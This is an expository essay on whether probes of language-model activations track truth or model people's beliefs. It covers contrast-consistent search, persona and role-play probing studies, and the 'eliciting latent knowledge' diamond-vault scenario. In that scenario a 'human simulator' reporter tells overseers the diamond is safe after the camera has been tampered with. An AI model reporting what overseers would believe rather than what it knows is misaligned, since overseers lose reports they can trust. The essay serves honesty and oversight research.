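# Whose belief, and how well informed: telling a truth feature in a language model from models of what people believe

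## Truth features, belief features and the problem of choosing between them

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Although nobody programs facts into it, it answers many factual questions correctly, so its internal numbers must contain information about the world. Some researchers try to read that information from the numbers instead of relying on what the model writes. They do this because a model that imitates human writing will reproduce human misconceptions, and a model that engineers reward for answers that look right to human raters can learn to make errors that the raters miss.

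Because people write the text that language models learn to predict, a model that predicts it well may contain estimates of both what people believe and what is true. These estimates agree on most questions, so anyone who finds a quantity inside a model that seems to represent truth has to work out whether it represents what people believe instead, and if so, which people.

### Activations, features and probes

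When a model processes a sentence, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a quantity that can be read from the activations and varies with some property of the input, such as its sentiment or whether it is true. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations while the model itself stays frozen. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Linear probes are popular partly because of a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes it as the view that a model's features for concepts have an approximately linear structure themselves, beyond being recoverable by linear methods.

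Researchers usually train the probe on statements with known answers. In many models, this work has found a single plane that separates true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". But Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models show no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one depends on how capable it is. They also found that a simple supervised probe is enough to detect the direction where it exists.

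A good score on labeled examples does not establish that the probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on scientific facts, where accuracy was 81 to 83 percent. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), the same kind of probe scored between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could have produced the good scores, including several that concern belief, such as that the sentence is true and commonly believed, that the scientific community accepts it, or that some person X believes it.

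### Why predicting text rewards tracking both

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one plausible reason why a next-word predictor would represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that represents "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax" as false can raise the probability that the writer will go on to call the Earth flat. In a corpus of news articles with factuality labels, they found that about 2 percent of event mentions were marked as certainly false, and that pairs of false mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. The effect is modest and comes from a single corpus, but it is consistent with their explanation.

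They also calculated the model's gain in a toy world where each text contains two claims, both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If the number of possible answers is very large, a model that uses the first claim to infer whether the text is correct or random saves H(ρ) bits in predicting the second, where H is the binary entropy. The saving is one bit when half the texts are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers trained on such data developed a linear separation between true and false contexts.

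In this toy world, however, "truth" means whatever answer appears most often in the training data for a given subject. The mechanism would work just as well for a widespread error, so the result explains why a model might track what reliable-sounding writers say, but only partly explains why it would track what is true. A stronger reason to expect a model to track the truth is that some text depends on real events. The next line of an election report depends on how people voted, whatever the pundits had expected, so a model needs some estimate of the facts to predict such lines well.

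The case for tracking belief is more direct. The same opening sentence continues differently in a geodesy textbook and on a flat-Earth forum because the writers believe different things. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) credits Andreas (2022) with arguing that language models infer the beliefs and goals of the people likely to have produced a text. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) add that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous individuals helps in predicting internet text.

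There are at least two kinds of feature to look for. The truth feature gives the model's own best estimate of whether a statement is true, while a belief feature gives the model's estimate of whether a specified person or group would believe the statement.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022 it seemed possible to find the truth feature without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work by proposing contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is still the clearest way to see the problem. Its premise was that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model are likely to obey. CCS is called a label-free method because it looks for a truth-like feature by its coherence alone, without using correct answers.

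CCS starts from yes/no questions. For "Are cats mammals?" it forms a contrast pair, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations on each. Since the most conspicuous difference between the two texts is the final word, the method subtracts from every "Yes" activation the average over all the "Yes" texts, and does the same on the "No" side. It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p for the "Yes" text and q for the "No" text. The probe's training objective, its loss, has two terms, and lower is better:

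- consistency: (p − (1 − q))²
- confidence: min(p, q)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for every text, so the confidence term penalizes any pair in which neither probability is near zero. The confidence term alone would also be insufficient, because the probe could minimize it by giving both texts a probability near zero. The table gives the loss for several possible outputs on the question "Is the Earth flat?"

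| Probe's output | p ("Yes") | q ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leans toward "No" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The truth | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| A flat-Earther's view | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training pushes a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 toward 0.99 and 0.01 however confident the model is, so CCS can at best recover verdicts, not probabilities. The last two rows matter more here because the loss has no term for accuracy and is exactly the same for both outputs.

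Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly (with a correction for bias toward one answer) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a run of wrong answers before each question, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent while CCS stayed accurate, which suggests that the method was not just recovering the model's output. But the datasets consisted of questions like whether a film review is positive or what topic a passage is about, and ordinary readers get most of these right. A feature for what a reader would say would therefore have scored about as well as a feature for the truth.

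A low loss does not guarantee even that much. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations, the probes reached very low loss but only 50 to 57 percent accuracy. In one layer the average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

The best known of the methods developed since CCS is internal coherence maximization (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. On questions about common misconceptions, fine-tuning on those labels worked as well as training on correct ones. But the method cannot pick out a concept that is not already prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised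 Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on statements by politicians, including CCS and a relative of internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

### A coherent believer passes the same test

Huben, in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022), calls a feature truth-like if it gives a statement and its negation the probabilities p and 1 − p. Any feature coherent enough to pass for the model's view of what is true is a candidate, including the flat-Earther in the table. The CCS loss does not fix which end of the probe's scale means "true", so on a single question the flat-Earther's error could be mistaken for a reversed scale. Over a thousand questions, however, the flat-Earther agrees that cats are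 mammals and that 22 + 59 is 81, and is wrong on a few topics. Flipping the scale would correct the wrong answers but reverse the right ones, and checking for coherence does not expose the errors.

People sometimes have no opinion, and the test can then penalize a belief feature. Suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance that Alice believes a statement and a 0.3 chance that she believes its negation, because she has probably never thought about it. The consistency term then adds a penalty of 0.16, and the confidence term adds 0.09. A feature for how confident Alice is avoids the consistency penalty as long as her confidence in a statement and in its negation add up to one. Negation consistency therefore penalizes clumsy representations of Alice's beliefs, as well as representations of her beliefs when she contradicts herself.

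Levinstein and Herrmann argue that demanding more coherence, for instance that the probabilities also respect "and" and "or", will not isolate truth. The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its denial, "false or not commonly believed", always sum to one, as they do for any proposition and its denial. Further rules of probability would exclude some such properties, but far from all of them. The problem is worse for beliefs. Real people are inconsistent, so a demanding enough test might detect a faithful simulation of one, but the more carefully the simulated person reasons, the more of these tests the simulation will pass.

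Farquhar and colleagues proved the general version as their Theorem 1. For any yes/no feature of the questions, there is a probe that outputs exactly that feature and achieves the lowest possible CCS loss. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a probe or whether a linear probe could express it.

In practice, the feature CCS finds therefore depends on which features stand out in the activations. In several of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, it found a fictional character's opinion. Researchers disagree about how many such candidate features a model contains. If coherence is not enough to distinguish them, the obvious remedy is to add some trusted answers.

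### The direct translator and the human simulator

Trusted answers also have a problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a year before CCS appeared. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The actions are too complicated for the humans in charge to follow, but the humans can watch the forecast video and approve a plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

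After some plans, the video shows a diamond even though the real one is gone, for example because a thief tampered with the camera or left a fake. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, so the model contains information that the video doesn't reveal. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple episodes in which humans can be sure what happened, hoping it will still answer honestly in complicated ones.

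Two different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator ignores most of that representation and uses only the footage, the actions and the forecast video to work out what a human who saw them would conclude. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as reporting what the human should believe, and the human simulator as reporting what the human would believe.

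The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every episode simple enough for the labelers to get right. Their loss on these episodes is identical, so the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If the labelers make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalized for being right. If the labels are all correct, the difference shows only when it does harm, after a plan fools the camera and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

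The human in this story is fairly definite, someone who sees the video and the actions and reasons as the labelers do (though Christiano and colleagues go on to give the labelers more and more help). But a language model is trained on the writing of millions of people, so "what a human would say" doesn't specify which human. This matters even in the vault example, where a guard at the monitor believes that the diamond is there, while an engineer with a day to examine the wiring might well suspect the camera. A belief feature is definite only once we specify its index, which consists of whose belief it is and what evidence, time, help and concepts that person has.

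Each index gives a different rival to the truth feature, and the rivals are wrong on different questions. A trusted answer about a tampered camera rules out a model of the guard's beliefs but may not rule out a model of the engineer's. The question is which of these rivals trusted labels can rule out, and whether some sufficiently well-informed person would correctly answer every question that people can label.

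## Five human candidates: reader, expert, author, community and idealized human

A flat-Earther might change his mind after a year with a surveyor's instruments, or he might find a way to explain the readings away. A feature for what he believes now and a feature for what he would believe after that year are different candidates, even though the person is the same. The definition of a belief feature therefore needs both parts of the index:

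B(who, information; statement) = the probability that this person, with this information, would give the statement.

"Information" is short for the second part of the index: evidence, time, help and concepts.

A model seldom has enough information to work out this probability exactly, so the feature can at best be an average over the possibilities. If a text leaves it equally likely that Alice is 90 percent sure of a statement and that she is 20 percent sure, B is 0.55 for the statement. Her probability for the negation is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so B is 0.45 for the negation, and the two values of B still add up to one.

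### What a person says, believes and has reason to believe

Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond in the vault for a fake. The monitor shows a diamond, but the guard has a bad feeling and believes that the real one is gone. He reports that all is well anyway, because his last false alarm got him into trouble. His belief is correct, but it contradicts both his evidence and his report. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which studies how language models handle what speakers say and how listeners interpret it, likewise separates the world, the speaker's evidence, her belief and her act. In one of its cases, something looks true when a character named Robin checks it, but an emotion makes her believe the opposite.

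B refers to belief, so for the guard it gives a low probability that the diamond is there, while a feature for what he would report gives a high one. This difference complicates the study of language models, because their training text records what people said. Representing an unspoken belief helps a model predict the text only where the belief affects the words, for instance when the guard tells his wife about his day.

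Experiments can also blur the difference between what a person says and what they believe. In one prompt by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice dislikes capitalism, so she always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. A feature that predicts her answers does not necessarily represent her beliefs, since someone who answers wrongly on purpose presumably knows the right answer.

The conclusion the guard's evidence supports is also different. It is roughly what a calmer guard would believe with the same footage and enough time to reason about it, so it already involves some idealization.

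### The typical reader

The typical reader is a member of some population and has the information that its members usually have. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* lists, as one possible rival to truth, the property of being either true or believed by most Westerners. Choosing a different population would change the property.

"Typical" is also ambiguous. Suppose that of 100 readers, 40 give a statement a probability of 0.05, 25 give it 0.6 and 35 give it 0.95. The average is about 0.5, the median is 0.6 and the most common answer is 0.05. Depending on the definition, the typical reader is undecided, mildly inclined to agree or almost certain that the statement is false.

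The average also passes coherence tests that the median fails. Imagine three readers, each certain that a different one of Anna, Ben and Carla won a race. The median probability is 0 for every runner, but the median for "Anna or Ben won" is 1, because two of the three readers are certain of it. The median passes the negation test that CCS relies on (0 that Anna won, 1 that she didn't), but it breaks the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. The average follows that rule, giving each runner 1/3 and "Anna or Ben" 2/3. A demanding coherence test would therefore tend not to rule out the average reader, although perhaps no actual reader holds the average view.

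Many readers have no view on a given statement. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, and a model playing Darwin in 1882 denied all knowledge of DNA. They classify modern facts as inaccessible to such a character, as distinct from claims he would have rejected. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that ordinary truth probes cannot represent this third status, because they classify every statement as true or false. Its examples of statements that are neither include contested claims, underspecified claims and claims about things absent from the training data.

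A researcher who needs a number for readers without a view could record 0.5, but that is also the number for someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. Asking readers without a view to guess gives a different result, because people guess by analogy. Someone who knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain may guess that it also freezes at a lower one, and so form a wrong opinion that she didn't have before she was asked.

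Reading a text can change what the reader believes. The typical person has different evidence before and after reading a persuasive article, so the index has to include whether they have read the text.

Choosing among these candidates makes no difference for the facts that fill most probing datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that truth probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

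### The relevant expert

The relevant expert is trained in the field a statement belongs to and knows what that field has found, but someone has to choose the field. If we choose experts by their credentials, astrologers are the experts on horoscopes. Choosing them by their track record instead puts a judgment about what is true into the definition, and the experts will then agree with the truth partly because we left out the people who were wrong.

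Experts also disagree with each other. Levinstein and Herrmann list "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" among statements that are too debatable or ambiguous to label. If half of economists gave it a probability of 0.9 and half gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.5, a view that none of them holds. Instead of averaging, researchers could follow the larger school, pick one economist, or treat the field as having no view. They can avoid the problem by labeling only questions on which experts agree, but then they cannot use the labels to tell which of these versions of expert opinion a feature follows when experts disagree.

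Typical readers and experts can judge a loosely worded sentence differently even when nobody disputes the facts. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", a sentence from a dataset of scientific facts, is not unambiguously true. A physiologist would add balance and the sense of where one's limbs are. If the labelers mark the sentence as true, the label matches the typical reader's judgment rather than the expert's.

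A prompt can also specify an expert by conduct. Farquhar and colleagues reuse a prompt about a Professor Smith, who is told to take each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This describes a careful person without naming a field. It also creates another gap between what the expert says and what the expert believes, because a professor who is 95 percent sure of an answer would decline to give it.

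### The author

The author is whoever wrote the text the model is processing, with what that person knew at the time. The author changes from text to text, so B for "The Earth is flat" is high on a flat-Earth forum and low in a geodesy textbook. Of the five candidates, next-word prediction probably rewards this one most directly.

Fiction makes it unclear whose belief is relevant. A detective in a novel may be convinced that the butler did it, while the narrator is noncommittal and the novelist knows it was the cook. A model needs the detective's belief to continue the detective's dialogue and the novelist's plan to anticipate the last chapter. Lies raise the problem of the guard again, because the author believes one thing and writes another. With a press release, one person types it and another approves it, and perhaps neither believes it.

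When a model writes the text itself, the nearest thing to an author is the character it is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines how probes meant to detect lies behave when that character is, say, a conspiracy theorist. The character can sincerely believe a false claim, so a feature for the author's beliefs would represent the claim as believed, while a truth feature would represent it as false.

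Historical characters allow a cleaner comparison. Sturgeon and colleagues compare false statements that a person would have endorsed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, the comparison varies the person's belief while keeping truth fixed. Darwin, for example, would have endorsed "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Physicists of his day thought that light needed a medium to travel through, which they called the luminiferous aether. Besides ten historical figures, the study uses five generic characters from the same periods, to reduce the influence of any one person's biography. A generic Victorian is closer to a typical reader of 1882 than to any particular author.

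### The community

On the simplest definition, a community believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account of group belief. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that it does not match how people ordinarily speak of what groups believe, and she proposed a model of joint acceptance. As *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) states the model, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body.

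The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* describes a jury that can justifiably believe something as a body that none of its members privately believes. The jurors have heard damaging hearsay that the rules of evidence exclude. Without it, the jury as a body has enough evidence to justifiably believe that the defendant is innocent. But each juror takes the hearsay into account and privately believes that he is guilty, so a count of private beliefs gives "guilty".

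A creed that begins "We believe" is a less formal example. Cockayne (2020) argues that a summary of what most churchgoers privately believe would probably get the Church's belief wrong, and that even an accurate summary would miss the normative significance of reciting the creed. Gilbert explains that significance in *Remarks on collective belief* (1994), where she argues that a joint commitment obliges members not to speak in certain ways, which is why a member who contradicts the group's view may get an offended rebuke.

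Some philosophers doubt that a joint position of this sort is really a belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* traces the doubt to Gilbert's description of a joint commitment as a commitment to "doing something as a body", which sounds more like an action, and proposes a different way to construe joint commitment. Whether the position counts as a belief matters little for telling features apart, because a community's official answers can form a consistent set either way, and representing them would help a model predict the community's text.

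Private and public views can also differ without any agreement. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view but think most of the others accept it. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in a laboratory doubt that its best-known method works, and 80 think most of their colleagues trust it. In a poll, most would privately express doubt but say that their colleagues trust the method. If nobody wants to be the first to voice doubt, the laboratory's papers will also express trust.

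On the philosopher Mohammad Shokri's account, a group believes a claim only if a sufficient majority of its members believe it, given considerations based on the group, and also believe that the majority does. The laboratory would then not believe in its method as a group, because most members don't believe in it themselves. On Gilbert's account it could, provided the members had committed themselves to the method as a body.

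Anyone who claims that a feature represents a community's beliefs has to specify whether they mean the members' private beliefs or their joint position. A model learns about communities mostly from what their members write for one another. I expect that text to represent the joint position much better than the private doubts, which members express only in places like anonymous posts and memoirs.

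### The idealized human

The idealized human has far more time to think than any real person. This human could also be given more evidence, more help or new concepts, and each combination gives a different candidate. The vault example shows how much these additions matter, because Christiano and colleagues consider a series of increasingly well-informed humans who might supply its labels.

They start with an observer who watches the video and sees the list of actions. They then consider an operator who planned the tampering and so knows what to look for. In their example, the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 90 and 17 and finds nothing wrong. With enough time, the observer would check all hundred and find the tampering, using the same evidence and concepts.

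More time does not help if the attack depends on physics that humans don't understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine AI assistants that help people run experiments and learn new ideas, which adds help, evidence and concepts at once. Enlarging a person's concepts can improve their answer, but it can also leave them without one, as in the last case they imagine, a human who adopts whatever picture of the world best predicts the video. That picture might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond, and it would then be unclear how this human could answer a question about one.

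The definition also has to specify who is being idealized, because different people might not reach the same answers even with enough time and evidence. If a flat-Earther and a physicist would not, their idealized versions are different candidates.

### Why information ranks only some of the candidates

One index ranks above another if it includes all the other's evidence and concepts and allows at least as much time and help. On a question about light, the typical reader usually ranks below the physicist, who ranks below the same physicist with unlimited time. The order depends on the question, since a typical reader may know more than the physicist about a popular television series.

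Authors have no fixed place in this ranking, because a text may come from a leading scientist or from a child. Some authors also can't be ranked against an expert, since each knows something the other doesn't. A diarist knows what she had for breakfast and a nutritionist doesn't, but the nutritionist may know much more about how it affected her.

A community's joint position is even harder to rank by how well informed it is. The jury reaches its position on less evidence than any single juror has, because it has to disregard the hearsay. Two communities with the same information can also commit to opposite positions. The five candidates are therefore only partly ordered, and a label that rules out everyone below a certain level of information may not rule out all authors and communities.

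A higher rank also doesn't guarantee a better answer to every question, because evidence can mislead the better-informed person. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90 percent of cases but also comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. If a healthy patient tests positive, a doctor who sees the result should raise the probability of disease from 1 percent to about 15 percent, which is further from the truth than the estimate of someone who never saw the result. Over many patients, though, the doctor's probabilities will be more accurate.

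### Six statements

The table compares the five candidates with the truth on six statements. The reader is a typical adult today, and the expert works in the relevant field today. The author is whoever wrote the text in brackets. The community is an imaginary online forum for parents with a pinned guide that debunks health myths. Its members jointly accept the guide, although most still privately believe the myths, and the table gives their joint position. The idealized human has unlimited time and paper and all the evidence that survives today. The numbers are rounded illustrations, and 0.5 can mean either an even chance or no view.

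| Statement (and its source) | Reader | Expert | Author | Community | Idealized human | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya (an atlas) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis (a grandmother's letter) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The freezing point of water decreases as altitude increases (a physics teacher's true-or-false quiz) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
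| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves (an 1880s physics text) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of π is even (a puzzle column) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | same as truth | 0 or 1 |
| Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died (a philosophy essay) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The statement about Tripoli, from one of the datasets that Levinstein and Herrmann used, has the same value in every column, so a thousand statements like it would not distinguish any of the five candidates from truth.

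The claim about knuckles is a misconception covered by TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because language models tend to repeat common errors. On this claim, the reader and the author differ from the expert, the community, the idealized human and the truth. If the community column showed private beliefs instead, it would match the reader's.

The freezing point of water in fact rises very slightly with altitude, because ice takes up more room than water and so lower pressure favors it. This statement separates the reader and the community from the other four columns, but less sharply than the statement about knuckles does, since someone at 0.5 is undecided, not wrong. The teacher's belief matches the truth here even though the sentence she wrote is false, because she wrote it as a quiz item and doesn't believe it.

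The aether example separates the author from every other column. It also separates the reader and the community from the expert, the idealized human and truth. An expert from the 1880s would have agreed with the author, so the index of an expert needs to include a date.

Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, but a human with unlimited time could compute it without any new evidence. The statement about this digit therefore separates the idealized human and truth from the reader, the expert, the author and the community. Of the six statements, only this one distinguishes the expert from the idealized human.

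Time does not help with Caesar's hair, because the evidence is gone. The last statement separates truth from all five candidates, and no other statement in the table separates it from the idealized human. (Whether there is a truth about facts that are lost for good is a separate dispute.)

People can supply trusted labels for the first four statements, but on those the columns for the expert, the idealized human and truth are identical. The columns differ on the digit of π and Caesar's hair, which nobody can label. The difference would not show up inside a present-day model either. A truth feature gives the model's best estimate, which is about 0.5 for both statements. The model also cannot know what the idealized human would find by computing the digit, so its estimate of that person's belief averages out to 0.5 as well.

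## Evidence that models represent the beliefs of different people

A belief feature is a rival to the truth feature only if models contain it, and researchers disagree about how many such features a model has. In 2022 Burns, who led the work on CCS, expected only a few. He argued that on a random question, it may help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but it would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would agree. He hoped researchers could list all of a model's truth-like features and then identify its own view with very little extra information. Huben was skeptical. He thought language models might contain hundreds of truth-like features because they are good at role-play. For example, they might have one for each of many political outlooks, which disagree in complicated and overlapping ways. Farquhar and colleagues also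 rejected Burns's estimate, because models can represent very many features and other people's beliefs are useful for predicting text.

The two sides were partly counting different things. Burns made an exception for prompts that ask what Gates thinks, so he was counting features that a model computes on almost any input. His critics also counted features that a model can compute when the text makes them relevant. A model could have two or three of the first kind and thousands of the second. If a feature for Gates's beliefs appears only when a prompt mentions Gates, researchers can avoid it by leaving him out of their prompts. But a belief feature that the model computes on every input could be mistaken for the truth feature in any dataset.

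### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free methods would find a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. They used three models from Google and DeepMind, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most, and a method that sorts activations into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

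In the first experiment with a character, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review and states that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. The contrast pair completes the sentence "I think it is" with "positive" and with "negative". Without Alice in the prompt, the label-free methods classified the reviews accurately. With her in it, they predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained that information, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. The effect was weaker in a model that Google had trained to follow instructions, and a similarly clear result required repeating her opinion several times in the prompt.

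Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not be tracking Alice's belief. The word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in each text, once as Alice's opinion and once as the final answer, and a feature for whether the two words match would predict her opinion perfectly. Another of their experiments supports this. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", again at random, and many of the CCS probes learned to tell which word was there. Those words don't express anyone's belief, so finding Alice's opinion is weak evidence that the model represents her beliefs.

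Their next experiment, with the Alice who dislikes capitalism, removes the matching words. The prompt shows her answers to several example questions but not to the final one. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers Alice would give about companies but were still accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. PCA and clustering mostly still gave the correct answers.

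Word matching cannot explain this result, but a simpler explanation than belief remains. The examples set a pattern of wrong answers about companies, and a model that predicts text will predict more of them. A feature that tracks which answer is likely to come next would therefore also reverse on companies, even if the model represented nothing about Alice's mind.

Von Klinski and colleagues separated a character's belief from what she is likely to say. They prompted the model to play a persona such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. They then measured how often various probes rank the correct answer above the one the persona believes. A probe scores 1 if it always ranks the correct answer higher, 0 if it always ranks the persona's answer higher, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four of the nine earlier probes scored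 at least 0.99. A probe trained on plain true and false statements scored only 0.62, so the persona's belief may have influenced it. One probe scored 0, but this score is hard to interpret because the probe also ranked most answers the wrong way round in ordinary role-play.

Instructions misled the same probes much more easily. When the correct answer broke a formatting rule (round brackets instead of square ones) and the wrong answer followed it, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4. A probe that seems to track a character's beliefs during role-play may therefore be responding to whether the answer follows the instruction to play that character.

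### Agreement and political leaning

Canavan and colleagues repeated the opinion test on school mathematics problems with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to the chosen solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The larger drop from a character's agreement does not establish that the model represents the character's belief, because in ordinary text an expression of agreement also helps predict what comes next.

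Their test on politicians' statements is more relevant to communities, because the prompt contains nobody's opinion. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated, so leaning gave no clue to correctness. When the prompt was about leaning, all the methods sorted the statements by leaning, as intended. When it was about correctness, only methods that combined many PCA directions stopped sorting by leaning. The others still did, including a probe trained on correct labels for simple number comparisons. The model appears to compute something like political leaning even when not asked to, so Burns's count would have to include that feature.

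Political leaning is not yet a belief feature, however. A feature for what the left believes should be near 1 for "Paris is in France", and so should a feature for what the right believes. A leaning feature behaves more like the difference between the two:

leaning(statement) ≈ B(left; statement) − B(right; statement)

If 80 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right accept a claim about taxes, the difference between the two rates is 0.6. The difference is 0 for both "Paris is in France" (1 − 1) and "Paris is in Norway" (0 − 0), so it does not distinguish an obvious truth from an obvious falsehood. A model could also sort by political leaning fairly accurately using topics and vocabulary. The experiment shows that the model represents something about how two communities differ, but it does not show that the model represents what either community believes.

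### Fifteen historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues instead had the model play the person, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model from Alibaba. For each of 15 characters, they used 120 false statements that the person would have endorsed ("era-believed") and 120 that the person would have rejected ("era-false"). They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, then measured how its scores changed when the model took on a character.

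When a system prompt told Llama to be one of these people, the probe's scores changed selectively. In one layer, the average raw score, before conversion to a probability, fell by 1.88 for era-false statements and by 1.61 for statements that were true and accepted in the person's time, but by only 0.91 for era-believed statements. So the scores of the character's errors fell less than those of other statements, but the probe did not start to classify these errors as true.

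In a later layer, the difference between the two changes was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character, and 0.46 when the prompt contained 32 questions and answers about the person's life. It was positive for every character under all three methods. But on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, fine-tuning raised the statements believed in the character's era by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character about 98 percent of the time, so they had clearly adopted the role, but the truth probe can still classify Darwin's errors as false when a model speaks as Darwin.

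Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found something similar for isolated facts. They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each false claim, such as "cakes usually bake at 450°F", and kept the most effective one. The prompted model often used the claim in related tasks, but it tended to abandon the claim when challenged, and its activations remained distinct from those for things it knew. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim worked much better, and often made the activations resemble those for genuine knowledge, except when the claim contradicted basic facts about the world. A prompt therefore usually gives the model a view to express without changing its own, but training can change which claims the truth probe classifies as true.

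More intensive character training has an intermediate effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a short description of each character's worldview and trained the model to answer in line with it, which raised the era-believed statements by 0.12 in Llama. They trained another model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, which makes it misbehave much more broadly. This raised falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. The two increases were measured on different statements, so they are only roughly comparable.

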